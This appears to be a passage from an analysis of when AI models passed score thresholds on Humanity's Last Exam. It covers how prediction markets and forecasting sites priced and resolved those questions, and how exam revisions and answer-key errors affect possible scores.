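| Developer, no tools | Claude Mythos Preview, 56.8% | 7 April 2026 |
| Artificial Analysis, text only | Claude Fable 5, 53% | June 2026 |
| Scale leaderboard | 54.8% or lower | Between 6 May and 24 November 2026 |
| CAIS dashboard | | |

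The first row is open to dispute because GPT-5.2 Pro only equalled 50% and Zoom's system combined several models. The first single model above 50% was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which Zoom lists at 50.2% on 27 January 2026, or 1,255 correct answers, five more than half. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 followed on 5 February with 53.1%, the first single-model score above 50% by more than its margin of error. By 19 February, two Google models had also passed 50%. Even a strict reader would therefore move the with-tools date by only eight weeks.

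Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to score above 50% without tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, introduced the model and reported a score of 56.8%, which is 170 correct answers more than half. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the next highest score, 44.4%, in the comparison posted in be7a's *System Card* (2026), a Hacker News thread about the release. Opus 4.6 scored 40.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 39.8%.

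Mythos Preview scored 64.7% with tools. Anthropic let the model search the web, run code and work through up to 3 million tokens of text, condensing its working notes every 50,000 tokens. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, used Opus 4.6 to check every transcript for answers taken from such sites, and marked confirmed cases wrong. Opus 4.6 also graded the answers, whereas Scale AI uses o3-mini, so the result isn't strictly comparable with scores on Scale's leaderboard.

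Outside testers took longer partly because Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with added safeguards, came out on 9 June. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model scored 53% on Artificial Analysis's test, the highest score there at the time.

But Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it with a fallback that sent flagged questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so some of the correct answers were not Fable 5's. Nine per cent of the 2,158 text questions is about 194. If Opus 4.8 got 45% of those right, it supplied about 87 correct answers, and Fable 5 would have scored about 49% without them. This is a rough estimate, since Opus 4.8's score on those questions is unknown. By August, a model with no fallback listed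 had also passed 50%. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* listed that model, Claude Opus 5, at 54.9% and Fable 5 at 55.5%.

Scale AI's leaderboard lagged because of which models were on it, not because Scale AI marked more harshly. Octagon AI, a site that follows prediction markets, gives Gemini 3.1 Pro's score as 46.4% on Scale AI's leaderboard on 6 May and about 44.7% on Artificial Analysis's test. Both are slightly above the 44.4% in the April comparison. By 24 November, only one model on Scale AI's leaderboard had scored above 50%, with 54.8%, plus or minus 1.9 points. The next best score was 46.5%.

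It is unclear when the CAIS dashboard first showed 50%, though prices on Kalshi give a hint, discussed below.

### The newest scores

The highest reported score is 74.2%, for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* labels this score "with tools" in a table that also lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 67.7%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.6% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57.2%.

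The rise has been uneven. The with-tools record rose from 53.0% at the end of December to 64.7% in early April, and then Fable 5 scored slightly lower, at 64.5%, in June. Most of the gain since then came with Fable 5.2. OpenAI's scores barely changed between the spring and the autumn. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 58.7% in March, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 57.2% in April, and GPT-6 Astra later scored 57.2% as well.

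Anthropic's table has no score for Fable 5.2 without tools. Tools added 13.1 points for Opus 4.6 and 7.9 for Mythos Preview. If they added a similar amount for Fable 5.2, it would score about 61% to 66% without them, still well above every score on the Scale leaderboard in late November.

### Polymarket's June questions

Polymarket ran separate questions on OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, each with several score thresholds. A threshold would resolve "yes" if the Scale leaderboard listed any model from that family with at least that score by the end of 30 June 2026, New York time. A model that Scale AI had not tested could not count, even if its developer reported a high enough score.

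"GPT at 50% or more" had an erratic spring.

| Date in 2026 | Price of "Yes" |
|---|---|
| 22 April | 59 cents |
| 25 April | 38 cents |
| About 13 May | 57 cents |
| About 16 May | 27 cents |
| Mid-June | 12 cents |

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and reported 52.2% with tools, or 57.2% for the Pro version. Although both scores were above 50%, the market price fell by about 20 points, according to the price tracker Orrery. The most likely explanation is that traders knew the Scale leaderboard measured models without tools and had concluded that GPT-5.5 would fall short there. GPT-5.5 was also one of the few launches that could be expected before the deadline, so its release left fewer chances to pass 50%.

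The swing in May is harder to connect to any news. Polymarket's *Score OpenAI GPT au dernier examen de l'humanité d'ici le 30 juin*, the French version of the page, showed a price of 57% and a total volume of $22,916. About three days later, the English version, *OpenAI GPT score on Humanity's Last Exam by June 30*, showed 27% and a volume of $23,124, after only $208 of additional trading. By mid-June, Struct's *Will OpenAI GPT score at least 50 on Humanity's Last Exam* listed trades of about $2 or less, at prices implying probabilities from 12% to 29% within seven hours. The market had 224 traders in all, but very few were setting the price at any given moment.

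The price of "Claude at 50% or more" fell from 51 cents to about 7 cents during April, when Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had scored 56.8% without tools. The fall again had more to do with the market's source, Scale AI's leaderboard, than with the score. Mythos Preview was open only to selected organisations, so Scale AI might never list it, and the public Claude models were much weaker. Accrue's *Will an Anthropic Claude model score at least 55%* shows prices on about 8 June of 23% for a Claude score of at least 45%, 8% for at least 50% and 4% for at least 55%. The price for at least 35% was 100%, which suggests that the best Claude model on the leaderboard then scored between 35% and 45%.

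Anthropic released Fable 5 the next day. Traders who had paid 8 cents now needed Scale AI to test the model within three weeks and to count any answers from its fallback model.

How Polymarket settled the two 50% questions is unclear. On 24 November the Scale leaderboard still had only one score above 50%, so at most one question can have resolved as "yes", unless Scale AI had removed another score above 50%. The last prices favoured "no" on both, but the Claude price predates Fable 5 and came from a market with only about $2,000 in trades.

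### Kalshi and Good Judgment Open

Kalshi asked what the highest score on HLE would be before the end of 2026, with contracts at thresholds from 50% to 90%. According to the rules that Octagon AI reproduces, any language model can qualify, the score is verified on a CAIS website, and a contract closes early if a model reaches its threshold. The rules don't mention tools.

Good Judgment Open's question uses a narrower source, the CAIS dashboard. The site's staff will read the highest score in the dashboard's HLE column on 18 December 2026, at about 5 p.m. New York time. Forecasting stops the day before. Subtracting neighbouring Kalshi prices gives a forecast in the same brackets as Good Judgment Open's.

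| Highest score | Good Judgment Open, 7 February | Kalshi, May or June |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 0% | 13% |
| 50–55% | 34% | 24% |
| 55–65% | 45% | 24% |
| 65–75% | 21% | 18% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 21% |

The Good Judgment Open figures are from the day after the question opened. The changes displayed beside them show that the forecast started as an equal split between the seven possible answers, so the figures may reflect only one or two people's predictions. Forecasters gave no chance to a final score below 50%, although the dashboard's best score on 2 February was 38.3%. Anthropic had announced a score of 53.1% for Opus 4.6 the day before the question opened, and forecasters may have started from that number without noticing that the model had used tools to get it.

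Kalshi's prices imply a median of about 62%, but they are rough. Traders had exchanged only 350 contracts on the 50% threshold, and they had last paid 7 cents for "at least 90%" but 6 cents for "at least 85%", which should cost at least as much because it is easier to reach.

The 50% contract last sold for 87 cents in that snapshot, at least six weeks after Anthropic had reported 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. In late August it was still trading at about 97 cents. If developers' announcements had counted, Kalshi would have closed the contract in April. Buyers at 97 cents apparently thought it nearly certain that CAIS would list a score of 50% by the end of the year. The 3-cent discount reflected the wait for payment and the chance that CAIS would not update its page in time.

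This also suggests that no model had reached 50% on the CAIS dashboard by late August, if the dashboard matches the page Kalshi uses. Kalshi's rules mention a CAIS website but don't name the dashboard.

A developer's score can't directly settle Good Judgment Open's question, because the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tests the models on its dashboard itself. The dashboard's 38.3% for Gemini 3 Pro was close to Google's own score without tools, so Fable 5.2's 74.2% is a poor guide to its result there. The outside scores, 54.8% on the Scale leaderboard and 55.5% in Artificial Analysis's August table, are better guides, but they fall on either side of the 55% bracket boundary. If CAIS has tested Fable 5.2 by 18 December, a score above 55% looks more likely than not. Forecasters also can't be sure that the dashboard includes questions with images, because it lists HLE under "text capabilities" while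 Good Judgment Open describes the exam as multimodal.

### The exam changes

On 17 September 2026, while both of those questions were still open, CAIS released a new version of HLE-Rolling, the edition of the exam that it keeps correcting. CAIS had spent about a year revising it, using internal checks and comments from outside experts. The organisers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their private set. Scale AI describes HLE-Rolling as a "fork" of the original and a "migration path" for researchers once the best models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the level at which mistakes in the exam prevent further progress.

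These two kinds of change push scores in opposite directions, and either could move a model across a threshold even though the model itself hasn't changed. Suppose a model answers 1,300 of the 2,500 original questions correctly, or 52%. If the organisers replace 200 of the questions it got right, and it answers only 50 of the new ones correctly, its score falls to 46%. Now suppose another model answers 1,200 correctly, or 48%, and the organisers fix 200 wrong answers in the key. If the model's answers to 100 of those questions were right but had been marked wrong, its score rises to 52%.

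Scale Labs also publishes a table called "Humanity's Last Exam (Diamond)". In October, *Leaderboards* gave the table's three best scores as 60.6%, 55.0% and 53.2%, the last for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The margins of error are about 3 points, compared with 2 on the original exam. By the standard formula, 53.2% with a margin of 3.07 points implies about 1,015 questions. The other two scores give similar results, so the Diamond set probably has about 1,000 questions, less than half as many as the original.

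In GPQA, a science benchmark, "Diamond" means a selection of the hardest questions. Scores on Scale AI's Diamond set are higher than on the original exam, perhaps because Scale AI selected for reliable answers as well as difficulty, or only because it tested newer models. How the set relates to HLE-Rolling is also unclear. The difference matters for forecasters because three models exceeded 50% on the Diamond table, while a month later only one did on the original leaderboard, so at least two of the three had no score above 50% there.

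Judging by the exam's history, a score labelled HLE-Rolling or Diamond shouldn't settle a forecasting question about Humanity's Last Exam unless that question's rules allow it. In April 2025, while Manifold's markets were open, the organisers replaced exam questions, declared the revised set the final exam and moved the earlier scores to a separate table. In 2026 they kept the original name for the existing set and gave the new versions their own names. Polymarket's June questions aren't affected, because they had expired before the September notice.

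Good Judgment Open's rules could still produce a different result. If CAIS put HLE-Rolling scores in the dashboard column headed "Humanity's Last Exam", the site's staff would have to decide whether to use those scores or hold to the exam they described. They would probably use the scores, because under the rules, what CAIS reports in that column determines the outcome.

### Wrong answers in the key

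Mistakes in the answer key are a minor problem for a 50% threshold, but they could determine whether any model can reach 85% or 95% without cheating.

In 2025 Skarlinski and colleagues at the research lab FutureHouse checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions against the scientific literature. They estimated that published evidence directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of the exam, so that error rate would affect around 5% of all questions even if the other subjects had no errors. The exam's makers reported in their *Nature* article that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a review of biology, chemistry and health. They put expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole public exam.

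Disagreement doesn't prove that the answer key is wrong, since the reviewing expert may be mistaken. But if the key is wrong in all 15.4% of cases, 385 of the 2,500 questions are faulty. A model that always gave the true answer would then get 2,115 marks, or 84.6%, which is 10 short of the 2,125 needed for 85%.

| Score | Correct answers needed | Share of the 2,115 sound questions |
|---|---|---|
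| 50% | 1,250 | 59% |
| 74.2% (Fable 5.2) | 1,855 | 88% |
| 85% | 2,125 | More than 100% |
| 95% | 2,375 | More than 100% |

The true ceiling may be a few points higher, because some of the disputed answers will be right and a model can make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. But to score 95% on the original exam, a model would have to match more than 250 of the disputed answers, and memorisation would be a more likely explanation for that than knowledge.

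Few traders on Manifold seem to have taken this into account. Most had little chance to, since the surviving prices for the question of when AI would reach 85% date from April 2025, before FutureHouse's check. With 2025 ruled out, those prices imply a 36% chance that AI would reach 85% in 2026. A year later, a contract on Kalshi that AI would reach 85% by the end of 2026 was priced at 6 cents.

Manifold has a companion question on whether a fully automated system will reach 85% before 1 January 2027, as verified by credible sources such as peer-reviewed papers. In early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, the best score was 10.8 points, or 270 questions, short. The 95% market's median is about the start of 2029, and its accuracy may depend more on which version of the exam counts than on progress in AI. On HLE-Rolling, corrected answer keys would remove much of the obstacle, but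 harder questions would add a new one. The surviving rules for the 85% question refer only to "the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark", a phrase written in 2025, when the exam had only one version.
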